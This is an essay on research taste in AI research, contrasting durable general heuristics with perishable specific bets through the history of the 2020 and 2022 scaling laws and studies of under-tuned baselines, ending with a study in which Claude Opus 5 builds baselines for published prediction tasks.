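# Durable and perishable heuristics in AI research judgment

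## Research taste and why it can go out of date

Research taste is skill at choosing problems and experiments, and at interpreting results, before anyone knows how the work will turn out. A researcher who trains language models might have thirty ideas and enough computing power to test three. One idea is a new optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training. Another is a stricter filter on the training text, and a third is a change to the attention layer, the part of the network that relates each word to the words around it. All thirty are plausible, but most are probably useless. Whichever three she tests, she will learn very little about the other twenty-seven.

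A researcher chooses what to work on using research heuristics, which are rules of thumb that raise the chance that an experiment or idea succeeds. Object-level heuristics predict that a particular technique, setting or architecture will work, for example "this family of optimizers beats the usual one" or "extra layers help more than wider layers". Meta-heuristics are general rules that name no technique, such as tuning the old method as hard as the new one, preferring methods that keep improving with scale, and finding out which part of a method causes the improvement. (The term "meta-heuristic" also has a different meaning, a class of optimization algorithms.) Most heuristics are easy to classify, but borderline cases need exact tests because a rule can sound general and still depend on one technology.

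Suppose she picks the optimizer. Her *baseline* is the existing optimizer, which she compares with the new one. Both have *hyperparameters*, settings that she fixes before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. Searching for good values is *tuning*, and a badly tuned baseline can make almost any alternative look good. If the new optimizer combines two changes, such as a different update rule and a different learning rate schedule, an *ablation* removes or replaces one of them to show what it contributed. Every run also has a *seed*, the number that fixes its randomness. Two runs that differ only in the seed end with slightly different scores, so a small gain may be luck. Because she can only train small models, and a trick that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, she would also like a *scaling curve*, a plot of performance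 against compute, data or model size.

All of this takes compute. Checking the optimizer properly could alone use up her three experiments, which is one reason the choice of idea matters so much.

### Why better choices act like more compute

As an invented example, suppose three of the thirty ideas on her list would work. If she tries three at random, she has a 28% chance of including at least one that works. If she can first rule out twenty ideas without losing a good one, three random picks from the remaining ten raise that chance to 71%. She would need to test about ten ideas to do as well by picking at random from the full list, so her judgment has the same effect as roughly tripling her compute.

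The same arithmetic applies to an automated researcher, an AI system that proposes experiments, has them run and decides what to do next. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a forecast of when AI systems will take over AI research, treats coding and taste as separate skills for this reason. Automating coding lets a project implement experiments faster, while automating taste makes it better at setting directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Once AI systems do all the coding, further gains in coding matter less and less because the project runs short of compute for experiments. The remaining way to improve is to get more value from each experiment. *IdeaTaste* (2026) also counts judging what to read as part of taste, and benchmarks such as *TasteVal* (2026) now measure taste in AI systems.

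The AI Futures forecasters consider a case in which AI systems have fully automated AI research and then improve only in taste, with no extra compute and no better coding. In their median case, each doubling of the speed-up from AI takes 20% longer than the last, but in 38% of their simulations, successive doublings get faster. These figures warrant caution because the forecasters say that only some of the parameters have an empirical basis and the rest are intuitive guesses.

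Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers whether limited compute would prevent AI systems from improving AI algorithms at an accelerating pace without additional hardware. According to Forethought, one of the strongest objections to this scenario is that progress requires compute-heavy experiments, so beyond some point only more compute would help. Taste could still matter, at least up to that point, because it affects how much a project gains from each of the large experiments it can run. The AI Futures forecasters point out that a project with a vast supply of AI labour could also shift towards research that needs less compute, a possibility their model leaves out. That shift would ease the compute constraint, but it would probably also give the project more ideas to choose from, which would make choosing well harder.

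### A stock that loses value

The AI Futures forecasters estimated how quickly AI systems gain research taste by looking at how quickly such systems had passed through the human range on various past measures. This approach may be flawed because the questions in most tests of skill stay fixed while the systems improve, whereas a researcher's skill has to fit a field that keeps changing.

Oliver Sourbut, who writes on AI safety and human reasoning, built an account of taste around that change in his essay *You Can't Skip Exploration* (21 May 2025) and restated it in a later comment on the AI Futures model. He argues that research output depends on how many experiments people run, how much general insight they draw from each result, and how well they choose the experiments. Choosing well takes both planning and taste, and he describes taste as a learned feel for which experiments will be informative.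 It includes coming up with good proposals and telling good proposals from bad ones, which are different skills, like those of a chef and a food critic. People develop taste through experience of experiments, either direct or second-hand, through textbooks and conversations with experts.

Taste is a kind of capital that a researcher builds up over years, and it depreciates. As experiments advance the field, researchers work in conditions that their old experience never covered, so that experience supports their heuristics less and less well. (People also age and get distracted, which is a separate loss.) Sourbut expects taste to go out of date slowly in steady fields and very rapidly in fast-moving ones such as AI. He doesn't estimate the rate, and in the comment he treats it as an open question, in effect the same question as how far taste generalises.

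The simplest equation that fits this description is a standard one for capital. Let $T$ be a researcher's stock of taste, $n$ the number of experiments she learns from each month, $s$ the amount that each one teaches her, and $d$ the share of the stock that goes stale each month. Then

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = sn - dT,$$

and the stock settles where learning balances loss, at $T = sn/d$. If $d$ doubles and nothing else changes, the taste she can sustain falls by half. If she stops learning altogether, half of her stock is gone after $\ln 2/d$ months, or about fourteen months at a loss of 5% a month. That is its half-life. The same word works for a single heuristic: its half-life is the time, or the amount of research done, after which half of its original advantage has gone. The choice of unit matters a good deal. A rule that lapses after a certain amount of research lapses sooner on the calendar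 when the research comes faster.

The equation also shows how an automated researcher might keep up. Copies of one system can share what each observes, which raises $n$ far beyond what a person could manage, and the essay lists this as an advantage of AI systems. A developer could also feed a system every textbook, laboratory log and expert interview in existence. Sourbut thinks this would help, but only as a one-time boost that then depreciates like any other taste, and he is unsure how far it would go. A system could also deliberate longer before each experiment, though he tentatively expects the returns to fall off sharply until new results come in. The quality of the shared experience matters too, since ten thousand copies practising on last year's problems would gain a great deal of experience but perhaps not much taste for this year's problems.

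The essay argues that some of the skill of exploring transfers between fields, including playfulness, open-mindedness and the habit of planning for novelty. The sense of what counts as novel or interesting in a given field comes only from experience in that field. The evidence is informal but reasonable. Expert researchers do contribute to other fields, almost always after gaining some depth there first. A researcher who seems to have good taste in every field is an awkward case for this view, but Sourbut suggests that she may just be quicker, or keener, to acquire local taste. If so, her apparent general rules are really a high value of $s$, which she could not pass on by writing the rules down.

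### Intuition and conceptual knowledge

Neel Nanda, who works on mechanistic interpretability (the study of what goes on inside trained networks), cuts taste up differently. He applies the word to every open-ended decision in a project, from the choice of problem to the question of which odd result deserves a second look. Two of the ingredients he lists are intuition, the quick sense that an idea is promising or a rabbit hole, and a conceptual framework, the explicit knowledge that lets a researcher generate hypotheses and say why an experiment should work. (He adds a strategic picture of the field, and conviction, which he warns tends to arrive well before good judgment does.)

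Whether a researcher holds a piece of knowledge as an intuition or as an explicit concept is a poor guide to how long it will last. The conceptual knowledge in Nanda's framework for his own field includes linear algebra, which will presumably last. It also includes current techniques such as sparse autoencoders, which separate a network's internal activity into features that people can interpret, and techniques like that can fall out of use within a few years. Intuitions vary in the same way. The sense that a result looks too clean would be useful in almost any science, while a feel for the right learning rate applies to one kind of model.

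Nanda compares training intuition to training a network, with research outcomes as the data, and the data are scarce. A single experiment may give feedback within hours or days, but a choice of problem may take months to prove good or bad, so judgment about problems develops slowest. If each lesson takes six months to learn and goes stale after a year, a researcher never has more than a couple of current ones to work from. Faster research could make this worse if the field changes faster than researchers can learn whether whole projects were worthwhile, but it might also shorten the wait for that feedback.

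Nanda also observes, and Sourbut agrees, that taste often transfers poorly from other fields and can bring counterproductive habits with it. This is a reason to doubt that most of a researcher's taste is portable.

### The argument in numbered form

That hope is still worth taking seriously, because if it holds, an automated researcher could speed up its own field without wearing out its own judgment. It comes to this:

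1. General rules keep their value as the field changes.
2. General rules supply most of what good choices need.
3. So a researcher who relies mainly on general rules loses little when research accelerates.

The conclusion depends on both premises, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a researcher gets 80% of her advantage over random choice from general rules that never lapse, and the rest from specific bets with a half-life of one year at the field's present pace. If she learns nothing new, she keeps 90% of her advantage after a year. If the field moves three times as fast, three half-lives pass in that year and she still keeps 82.5%, so she "loses little" from the acceleration. If general rules provide only 20% of her advantage, the same acceleration reduces the share she keeps from 60% to 30%. The result also depends on how long the rules last. If they provide 80% of her advantage but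 have a half-life of five years at the present pace, she keeps about 55% after a year at triple the pace.

The numbers are invented, and adding them assumes that the two kinds of rule contribute independently. In practice they may depend on each other. A perfectly tuned baseline is useless to someone with no good idea to compare with it, so losing specific knowledge could make the general rules less valuable too.

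Sourbut's essay gives some support to the claim that general rules last, since it describes broad principles of science that carry over from field to field. But Sourbut also holds that researchers master a field's taste only by working in it, which counts against the claim that general rules are enough. The list of thirty ideas raises the same doubt. Of the three best-known general rules, the preference for methods that improve with scale can help a researcher reorder the list before she runs any experiments. Tuning the baseline and checking ablations mostly help her read results, which is part of taste, but they do much less to help her choose which three experiments to run.

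## Telling general rules from specific bets

How general a rule is and how long it lasts are separate properties that are easily confused. Richard Hamming, a mathematician who joined Bell Labs in 1946, had watched transistors replace vacuum tubes. In *Learning to Learn* (1995), he warned graduate students that about half of what their other courses had taught them would be obsolete in fifteen years. He thought the usual advice to learn the fundamentals was glib until somebody defined a fundamental. He proposed two tests: one can derive the rest of the field from it, and it has been around for some time.

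He admitted that the tests were inadequate. One difficulty is that the first concerns generality and the second concerns age, and some rules are general but short-lived, or specific but long-lived. The tests agree in his own example, where knowledge of how to apply vacuum tubes lost its value along with the tubes, while the theory of feedback and the formula for an amplifier's gain carried over to newer devices.

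### Four combinations

A rough test of whether a rule is general is whether it would still make sense if today's architecture, optimizer and data were replaced with those of another period. "Tune the old method as hard as the new one" passes this test, while "use this learning rate schedule" fails. Judging how long a rule will stay useful requires a different test, because its wording doesn't show what changes in the field would make it stop working.

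| | Lasting | Short-lived |
|---|---|---|
| General | Compare methods fairly | Put most extra compute into model size |
| Specific | Use residual connections | A 2020 formula for a transformer's learning rate |

Fair comparison is a lasting rule because the reason for it applies to any two methods. If one method gets fifty tuning runs and the other gets two, the gap between their scores reflects the difference in tuning as well as the quality of the methods. A new architecture can't change that. Some historical evidence also suggests that advice of this kind lasts. Huang (2026) took a 1958 essay of advice to young physicists by the Nobel laureate Walther Bothe, adapted it for AI researchers, and found that it still applied remarkably well. This evidence is weak, though, because essays that aged badly are less likely to still be shared. Judging how much fair comparison matters in practice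 requires the evidence about baselines.

The rule about model size comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), a study from OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University. The paper advised putting most of any increase in compute into a larger model and comparatively little into more training data. This rule lasted about two years, even though it doesn't specify an architecture or optimizer and can be applied to any network with a size to choose. Kaplan and colleagues also conjectured that their scaling relations would extend to other generative models, such as those for images, audio and video.

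This rule was arguably a specific bet all along, since it rested on measurements of one family of models under one training procedure. Its wording was general, but that narrow evidence determined how long it lasted. A researcher who sorts rules by their wording would have classed it as general, and an automated researcher sorting a list of maxims could easily do the same.

Residual connections are shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output, so a signal can pass through many layers without each one having to reproduce it. The technique became popular in image recognition in the mid-2010s. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues described the width of a language model as the width of its residual stream, the running sum that these shortcuts create. In 2026 theorists were still studying why networks built this way improve with scale, as in *A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior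 in Normalized Residual Networks*. Continued use doesn't prove that nothing better exists, but a decade is a long time in machine learning. Residual connections have likely lasted because they solve a problem that almost any deep stack of layers has, whatever the data or task.

The last cell is the most crowded. One example from the same 2020 study has an expiry date that anyone can calculate. Larger models needed smaller learning rates, so Kaplan and colleagues set the rate for most of their runs with a rule of thumb, where $N$ is the number of parameters:

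$$\text{LR}(N) \approx 0.003239 - 0.0001395 \log N.$$

With the natural logarithm, the formula gives a learning rate of zero at about 12 billion parameters. Above that, the rate is negative, so training would increase the model's loss instead of reducing it. Kaplan and colleagues warned that the formula broke down above 10 billion parameters. Later that year, OpenAI presented GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

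General rules probably stay useful longer, because a rule that names no technique can't become obsolete just because one technique does. But this is only a tendency, so each rule needs its own evidence that it keeps its value.

### Two clocks

Hamming's fifteen years is a half-life on the calendar. Let $H$ be a rule's half-life measured in research done, and $r$ the amount of research that the field does each year. The half-life in years is then

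$$T = \frac{H}{r}.$$

If the field does ten times as much research each year and $H$ stays the same, $T$ falls to a tenth.

Only $H$ has a chance of staying fixed as research accelerates. Heuristics go out of date mostly because of what researchers do, such as running a better test, moving to larger models, or all adopting the same trick. For $T$ to stay fixed while research went ten times faster, each experiment would have to be ten times less likely to overturn an old belief. That could happen if the extra experiments nearly duplicated one another, but then it would be odd to say that research had sped up.

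Even $H$ is only a candidate, because some causes of expiry don't depend on the number of experiments. A rule that fails above a certain model size expires when somebody has the hardware to build a model that large, and chip production may not speed up along with the research. Experiments also differ in how much they change what researchers believe, so one large training run can overturn a belief that a thousand small ones did not.

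The predicted rate of obsolescence also depends on whether new research is counted as a proportion of existing knowledge or as an absolute amount. Hamming estimated that knowledge had doubled roughly every 17 years since Newton, so it would grow by about 84% over the 15 years in which half of the students' courses would go out of date. If half of the material becomes obsolete whenever knowledge grows by that proportion, a doubling time of three years would reduce the half-life to a little over two and a half years. If obsolescence instead depends on a fixed absolute amount of new knowledge, the half-life shrinks even at a constant growth rate. Seventeen years after the lecture, with twice as much knowledge in existence, the same amount would take less than nine years to arrive. Hamming said explicitly that such figures were back-of-the-envelope modelling, and nobody has measured which version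 is closer to the truth.

### How a bet expires

Thirteen years earlier, Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, had asked the more basic question of where heuristics get their power and how new ones originate. In *The Nature of Heuristics* (1982), he answered that a heuristic is hindsight in compact form, and that it works because the world is regular and continuous. A rule such as "in a situation like this, try that" works only if similar situations reward similar actions and future situations resemble the ones that produced the rule. A domain that changes slowly meets both conditions, but in one that changes quickly, a rule may be out of date before anyone has enough experience to formulate it.

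Lenat reasoned from two programs, AM and its successor EURISKO. AM searched for new mathematical concepts using a large body of heuristics, which *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* describes as guiding it towards fruitful topics, profitable experiments and plausible hypotheses. These heuristics were close to what we would call research taste. AM did well for a while and then ran out of discoveries, which the paper *EURISKO* attributes to its inability to discover powerful new heuristics. AM's discoveries had in effect taken it into new areas of mathematics, but its heuristics had not changed to suit them. *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* reports that getting a program to learn heuristics the way AM learned mathematics proved much harder than expected, with some success only after long effort. That difficulty may not carry over to current AI systems, which are very unlike these small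 symbolic programs, but heuristics probably still depend on a stable domain.

"The domain changed" covers several different events, however, and they call for different responses.

Sometimes a better test refutes the bet by showing that the advantage never existed or was much smaller than it looked. The essay *Two rules for good research taste* describes how one researcher spent years mastering Bayesian machine learning, which uses probability distributions to track a model's uncertainty, and then concluded that the evidence for Bayesian deep learning over ordinary deep learning was weak. This is his verdict on his own field, and others would dispute it. If he is right, a careful comparison at the start would have saved him those years.

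Sometimes a sound bet fails because the scale or setting changes. The learning rate formula worked well enough for the models that Kaplan and colleagues trained, but it stopped working above a certain size, and more care within the original range would not have prevented that. Hamming's boss at Bell Labs had become famous for using complex variables in network theory, and he disapproved of Hamming's use of computing machines. The boss's methods had been right for his own problems, but Hamming's lesson for students was that whatever makes them great may not suit the next generation.

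A bet can also succeed so completely that everyone adopts it. Residual connections still improve a network compared with one that lacks them, but knowing about them gives a researcher no edge over other researchers, because the standard code already includes them. Whether the bet has expired depends on which comparison matters. For an automated researcher choosing its next experiment, it is usually the comparison with other researchers, since "add residual connections" no longer belongs on a list of thirty new ideas. Knowing that they help is still useful, because a researcher who forgot it might propose removing them.

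General rules can become defaults too. If every laboratory tuned its baselines properly, doing so would give none of them an advantage, but a laboratory that stopped would soon be fooling itself about its results.

### The 2020 scaling laws and their revision

Researchers have since worked out in some detail why the rule about model size was wrong, so its history is worth tracing in full.

Training compute $C$ is approximately $6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens, the word-sized pieces of text on which the model trains. A fixed budget therefore forces a choice between a large model that sees little text and a small one that sees a lot. For each budget some model size gives the lowest loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. If the best size grows as a power of the budget, then

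$$N_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{a}, \qquad D_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{b}, \qquad a + b = 1.$$

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, excluding the embedding table, which converts tokens into numbers. They found $a = 0.73$ for model size and $b = 0.27$ for data. A developer who followed these exponents with a thousand times more compute would make the model about 155 times larger but train it on only about 6.5 times more text. They wrote that "big models may be more important than big data". The result helped determine the size of GPT-3. Several laboratories then built even larger models and trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens, roughly as many as GPT-3.

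Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and estimated the exponents in three ways:

- They trained each model size for four different lengths of time and picked the best model at every level of compute. This gave $a = 0.50$ and $b = 0.50$.
- They fixed nine compute budgets, varied the model size within each, and located the bottom of each loss curve, which gave 0.49 and 0.51.
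- They fitted a formula for the loss, $L = E + A/N^{\alpha} + B/D^{\beta}$, to all of the runs and solved it for the best allocation. This gave 0.46 and 0.54.

All three imply that model and data should grow roughly in step. The same thousandfold increase would make each about 32 times larger. (The third estimate was probably slightly low. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) attempted to replicate the fit, and the constants from that re-analysis imply an exponent of 0.51.)

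Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their prediction with a large run. Gopher, an earlier model, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. They used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 of the subjects and worse in four. The comparison was imperfect because Chinchilla also used a different optimizer and a slightly modified tokenizer, and they had only these two comparable runs at large scale. But the three estimates agreed, which makes it hard to attribute most of the improvement to the optimizer.

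Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the 2020 study's results differed so much because of its learning rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for all models, in which the rate decayed over 130 billion tokens, so measurements taken early in a run made short training look worse than it was. This explanation was plausible, and for about two years it was the only one published.

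Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They recreated the main features of the 2020 set-up, with more than 900 training runs on two datasets, and made corrections one after another. The exponent $a$ changed as follows.

| Set-up | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| As in 2020 | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Count the last layer's compute | 0.699 | 0.706 |
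| Shorten the warmup | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Match the learning rate decay to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size, without decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The last layer turns the network's internal state into a prediction over the whole vocabulary. It uses a small share of the compute in a large model, but leaving it out understated the compute of the smallest models by around 90%. The omission makes a small model's size and compute both look smaller by a similar factor. On a plot with logarithmic axes, this shifts the points for small models down along a line with a slope of one, which raises the slope of the fitted line from 0.5 towards one.

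Warmup is the start of training, when the learning rate climbs from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues fixed it at 3,000 steps, about 1.6 billion tokens, so many of the small models had to train for longer than they should have just to finish it. This made small models appear to need more data than they did, so the need for data seemed to grow slowly as budgets increased. The batch size, the amount of text processed at each step, was also the same for every model, which left the small ones with only a few hundred steps.

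Changing the learning rate decay hardly affected the exponent, and the final set-up had no decay. So the explanation from 2022 was wrong, although the exponents from that year held up.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a simpler diagnosis almost entirely with algebra. They rewrote the 2022 loss formula in terms of non-embedding parameters and restricted it to the small model sizes of the 2020 study. Fitting a power law to the result gave an exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which version of the constants they used. They also trained five tiny models and got exponents of 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 with embeddings excluded.

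The two diagnoses agree that the counting was wrong and the learning rate decay was harmless. They differ on how much else was wrong, partly because they explain different numbers. The 2020 study reported a raw exponent of 0.88 and, after correcting for batch size, an adjusted exponent of 0.73. Porian and colleagues reproduced the raw figure and needed several corrections to bring it down, while Pearce and Song explained the adjusted figure with only one correction and the small scale of the experiments. When Porian and colleagues kept the tuned optimizer but restored the old count and the old warmup, they got 0.717, so batch size explains much of the gap between 0.88 and 0.73. Their longer list of causes is probably closer to complete, because they used about a thousand times more compute than Pearce and Song and identified the warmup problem directly.

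The rule expired mainly because better tests refuted it, but the change of scale also contributed. An exponent near 0.73 describes the data fairly well when the embeddings are left out and the models are small, but it fails as a guide to large models, which is what developers used it for.

Its replacement has begun to go out of date for a different reason. The results fitted in 2022 imply that about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a training budget, but many developers now also care about the cost of running the model. A smaller model trained on more text than this optimum costs less to run, which matters when millions of people use it. By 2024, as Porian and colleagues noted, developers were increasingly training medium-sized models past that point. The ratio also varies with data quality, and work cited by Porian and colleagues found an exponent of 0.35 for a simpler type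 of network.

The procedure has outlasted both answers. In 2020, 2022 and 2024 alike, researchers trained many small models, fitted a curve and extrapolated.

### Would a general rule have caught the error?

Several general rules could have caught the error, at least in hindsight. The most obvious is to make comparisons fair, which here applies to model sizes rather than methods. Small and large models were compared as uses of the same compute, but both were trained with a warmup and batch size that suited the large ones.

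Kaplan and colleagues did tune learning rates and try a variety of schedules, and they found that the choice of schedule mattered little. But they judged this from models trained close to convergence, where further training hardly helps, while their main recommendation was to stop well short of it. In their caveats, they noted that short runs might tolerate higher learning rates, which they hadn't tried. They knew the general rule about tuning but applied it to the wrong runs. To apply it to the right ones, they would have needed the specific knowledge that warmup length mattered for small models on short runs.

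A check that took less compute was to vary a debatable choice and see whether the conclusion changed. Kaplan and colleagues had compared trends with and without embedding parameters and preferred to leave them out because the fits were cleaner. If they had recalculated the allocation exponent both ways, they would probably have seen it change considerably, without needing any new training runs.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also contained a warning in its own equations. Data had to grow with compute $C$ as $C^{0.54}$ to avoid overfitting, but the most efficient training used data that grew only as about $C^{0.26}$. At some point the predicted loss would fall below what so little data could support. The paper put this crossing at very roughly 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute and a trillion parameters, and concluded that the laws must break down there or earlier. It also speculated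 that the crossing might mark the point where a model had extracted everything text had to offer. The crossing looked many orders of magnitude away at the time, but Gopher's budget, about a year later, was roughly 6,700 petaflop/s-days. A rule to distrust fits when they conflict would have been useful here, although it wouldn't have shown which one to distrust.

Checking the 2020 advice took little compute. Porian and colleagues' optimizer sweep used less than a two-thousandth of the compute that went into Chinchilla. Hoffmann and colleagues also trained two models, one at the size each theory recommended, at under a five-hundredth of Gopher's compute, and the model sized by their own theory did clearly better. Anyone about to train a large model on the 2020 advice could have run the same comparison without knowing what was wrong with the advice.

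Nobody seems to have done so, or at least published it, before 2022. The teams that built GPT-3's successors were skilled, and presumably they all believed in fair comparison. The rules would probably have caught the error if somebody had thought to apply them to this belief, but it takes taste to suspect an influential result that fits the data very well. Hoffmann and colleagues made a smaller mistake of the same kind. They showed that a mismatched schedule raised the loss, but they didn't test whether it changed the best allocation, which was the question at issue.

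### The slot problem

General rules leave out specifics that researchers have to fill in. Researchers can't apply "use a strong baseline" until they know which baseline is strong now, or "tune what matters" until they know what matters. The rule may last forever, but those specifics go out of date as quickly as other specific knowledge.

*Two rules for good research taste* gives one such rule, which is to build on successful technology unless there is strong evidence for something new. It then recommends specific technology, namely deep learning and existing open-source code that can be extended. When its author began his doctorate, the only successful algorithm of its kind was PILCO, which learns a model of its surroundings and plans with it. PILCO succeeded because it kept track of its own uncertainty, which drew him to Bayesian methods. He was building on successful technology, as his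 rule recommends, but PILCO turned out to be more or less a one-off, and the Gaussian processes he worked on, a classic Bayesian method, were already falling out of favor.

Huang's adaptation of Bothe shows how much work it can take to fill in the specifics of a general rule. Bothe considered it a mortal sin for a physicist to quietly put a broken instrument aside. To make that useful in 2026, Huang had to work out what counts as a broken instrument in AI research, and he settled on flaky training scripts, leaking evaluations, silent data bugs and corrupted checkpoints. A physicist in 1958 who knew only the principle wouldn't have known where to look. The essay also warns that of a hundred ideas, perhaps ten are worth pursuing and one is the most promising, and that the hard part is spending the time to find it. That doesn't tell a researcher who has thirty ideas and can run only three experiments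 which ideas to choose.

A rule's lifespan should be measured by how long a researcher can fill its slot correctly. Suppose that comparing against the right baseline is very valuable, comparing against an outdated one is worthless, and half of all leading baselines lose their place within a year. For a researcher who stops following the field, the rule about baselines then has a half-life of one year, even though she still knows the rule perfectly well. A researcher who keeps up can refill the slot, but this takes reading and experiments, and more of both as the field gets faster.

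Some slots take more current knowledge to fill than others. A researcher choosing a strong baseline has to know what others have built so far. Repeating a run with a different seed requires only her own code and some spare compute, so she could do it just as well after five years away from the field.

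## Tuning the baseline as hard as the new method

Researchers often search hard for good settings for a new method but copy old settings for the baseline. This gives the new method a false advantage that is easy to calculate.

### Why the best of many trials wins

Suppose that two optimizers really are equally good. With either one, a researcher's score depends on the settings she picks, and it varies around an average of 70 points with a standard deviation of 0.5. She runs the old optimizer once, with settings from an earlier paper, and expects about 70 points. Then she runs the new one with 100 different settings and reports the best score. If the scores follow a normal distribution with average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected best of $n$ tries is

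$$\mu + \sigma e_n,$$

where $e_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For 100 tries $e_n$ is about 2.51, so she can expect a best score of about 71.25. The new optimizer seems to be 1.25 points better. It will also win almost every time she repeats the exercise, because the single run has only a one in 101 chance of beating all 100 others.

The false lead shrinks quickly once she tunes the old optimizer too.

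| Settings tried for the old optimizer | Its expected best score | Apparent lead of the new one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.00 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 70.28 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 70.77 | 0.48 |
| 50 | 71.12 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 71.25 | 0 |

Ten tuning tries on the baseline remove about 61% of the false lead and fifty remove about 90%, so she can get most of the benefit without tuning the baseline exactly as much as the new method.

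If the variation comes from the settings, 71.25 is a real score that anyone can get by copying them. The comparison is still wrong, because the old optimizer has equally good settings that nobody looked for. If some of the variation is luck, such as differences between seeds, that part of the lead will disappear when she repeats the winning run.

This model is crude. A researcher who adjusts her settings based on earlier results can do better than 100 random draws, which would make the false lead larger. But the argument holds as long as scores vary with the settings and one method gets more tries than the other.

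### One technique after another

In 2017, the standard network for language modelling was the LSTM, a design from the 1990s that reads text one word at a time, but researchers had reported better results with several newer designs. Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom ran an automatic search over the settings of the LSTM and its newer rivals, and the LSTM did best on two standard collections of text. The Transformer, the attention-based network behind current language models, has since replaced the LSTM, so that ranking is now only of historical interest.

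Two years later the same problem turned up in recommender systems, which predict what a customer will want next. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (Ellington, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 re-evaluation by Maurizio Ferrari Dacrema and two colleagues, who managed to reproduce seven neural methods and found that simpler heuristics could often beat six of them.

In 2021 Sharan Narang and colleagues tested dozens of published changes to the Transformer in one codebase, and most brought no meaningful improvement. This is weaker evidence about tuning, because the team kept the settings fixed instead of tuning them for each change. Some changes may have failed only because those settings suited the original Transformer.

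Ellington and colleagues list later cases too. In a 2023 comparison, one-layer linear models beat Transformers at long-term forecasting on nine datasets. In 2025, researchers tested seven deep learning models that predict how cells respond to genetic changes, and none outperformed simple baselines. In such cases the simple baseline may have been missing rather than badly tuned, but either way the new method looks better to readers than it is.

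### Optimizers for language models

AdamW has long been the standard optimizer for training language models, and many papers have claimed to beat it, usually by training 1.4 to 2 times as fast. In the most thorough recent test, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), Wen, Hall and colleagues compared AdamW with ten rivals. They found that many earlier papers had copied AdamW's learning rate from the GPT-3 recipe. Tuning that one number made AdamW up to twice as fast for a model with about 100 million parameters, so a rival no better than a well-tuned AdamW could have shown the full claimed speedup.

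They then tuned all eleven optimizers in three stages. On the smallest training runs, they varied one setting at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no further change helped. In one example, this doubled AdamW's warmup and halved its batch size, and the loss fell from 3.298 to 3.263. Next, they identified the settings whose best values shifted with model size or the amount of data, and re-tuned only those in longer runs on mid-sized models. Finally, they fitted a formula to the best values and used it to choose settings for models with 1.2 billion parameters. A full search for AdamW at that size lowered the loss by no more than 0.003 compared with the formula's settings.

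The study counted a rival optimizer as 1.4 times as fast as AdamW if AdamW needed 1.4 times as many tokens to reach the same loss. The largest speed-up was about 1.4, on models with 130 million parameters. At 1.2 billion parameters, the leading rivals were only about 1.1 times as fast. On ten benchmarks at the larger size, models trained with AdamW averaged 67.15%, against 66.98% for Muon, a rival that updates each matrix of weights as a whole instead of number by number. Curves fitted to these runs predict that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

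That decline with size is in dispute. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports that Muon and two similar optimizers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as well-tuned AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. It adjusted the learning rate and weight decay (a setting that keeps the weights small) by explicit rules as the models grew wider. Wen and colleagues had checked their formula with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters for AdamW but not for Muon, so the baseline may have had the better settings in their study. The two studies also differ in other ways, including the training data, so uneven tuning may not be the whole explanation.

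Fair tuning also protects new methods. The best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW, but 0.6 for a rival optimizer, Lion, and about 0.5 for another, Kron. Kron needed that higher value to beat AdamW, so a researcher who gave every optimizer AdamW's settings to be fair would have rejected it.

The same study suggests a way to use the rule before running any experiments. The paper that introduced SOAP, another optimizer in the comparison, was one of the few whose authors had tuned AdamW independently. Its claimed speed-up of 1.4 came closest to what Wen and colleagues measured. A researcher who can test only three of thirty published ideas could reasonably favor those whose inventors had tuned their baselines, and discount the other claims. This makes the rule somewhat more useful for choosing experiments, although it doesn't help with ideas that nobody has tested yet.

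### Baselines built by Claude Opus 5

Building a strong baseline for somebody else's problem takes time that peer reviewers rarely have. Ellington and colleagues gave the job to Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic. They took 36 prediction tasks from papers in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals that had each proposed a new deep learning method. The tasks included predicting how well organic compounds dissolve and estimating finger force from neural recordings.

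In each attempt the model wrote one script and ran it once, for at most 30 minutes. It had four processors and no graphics chip, internet access or pretrained weights. Ellington's team made five independent attempts at each task and scored them by the share of the published gain that the baseline recovered:

$$S = \frac{M_{\text{baseline}} - M_{\text{trivial}}}{M_{\text{published}} - M_{\text{trivial}}}.$$

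Here $M$ is a score on test data, and the trivial predictor does something like always guessing the average. A value of 1 means the baseline matches the published method.

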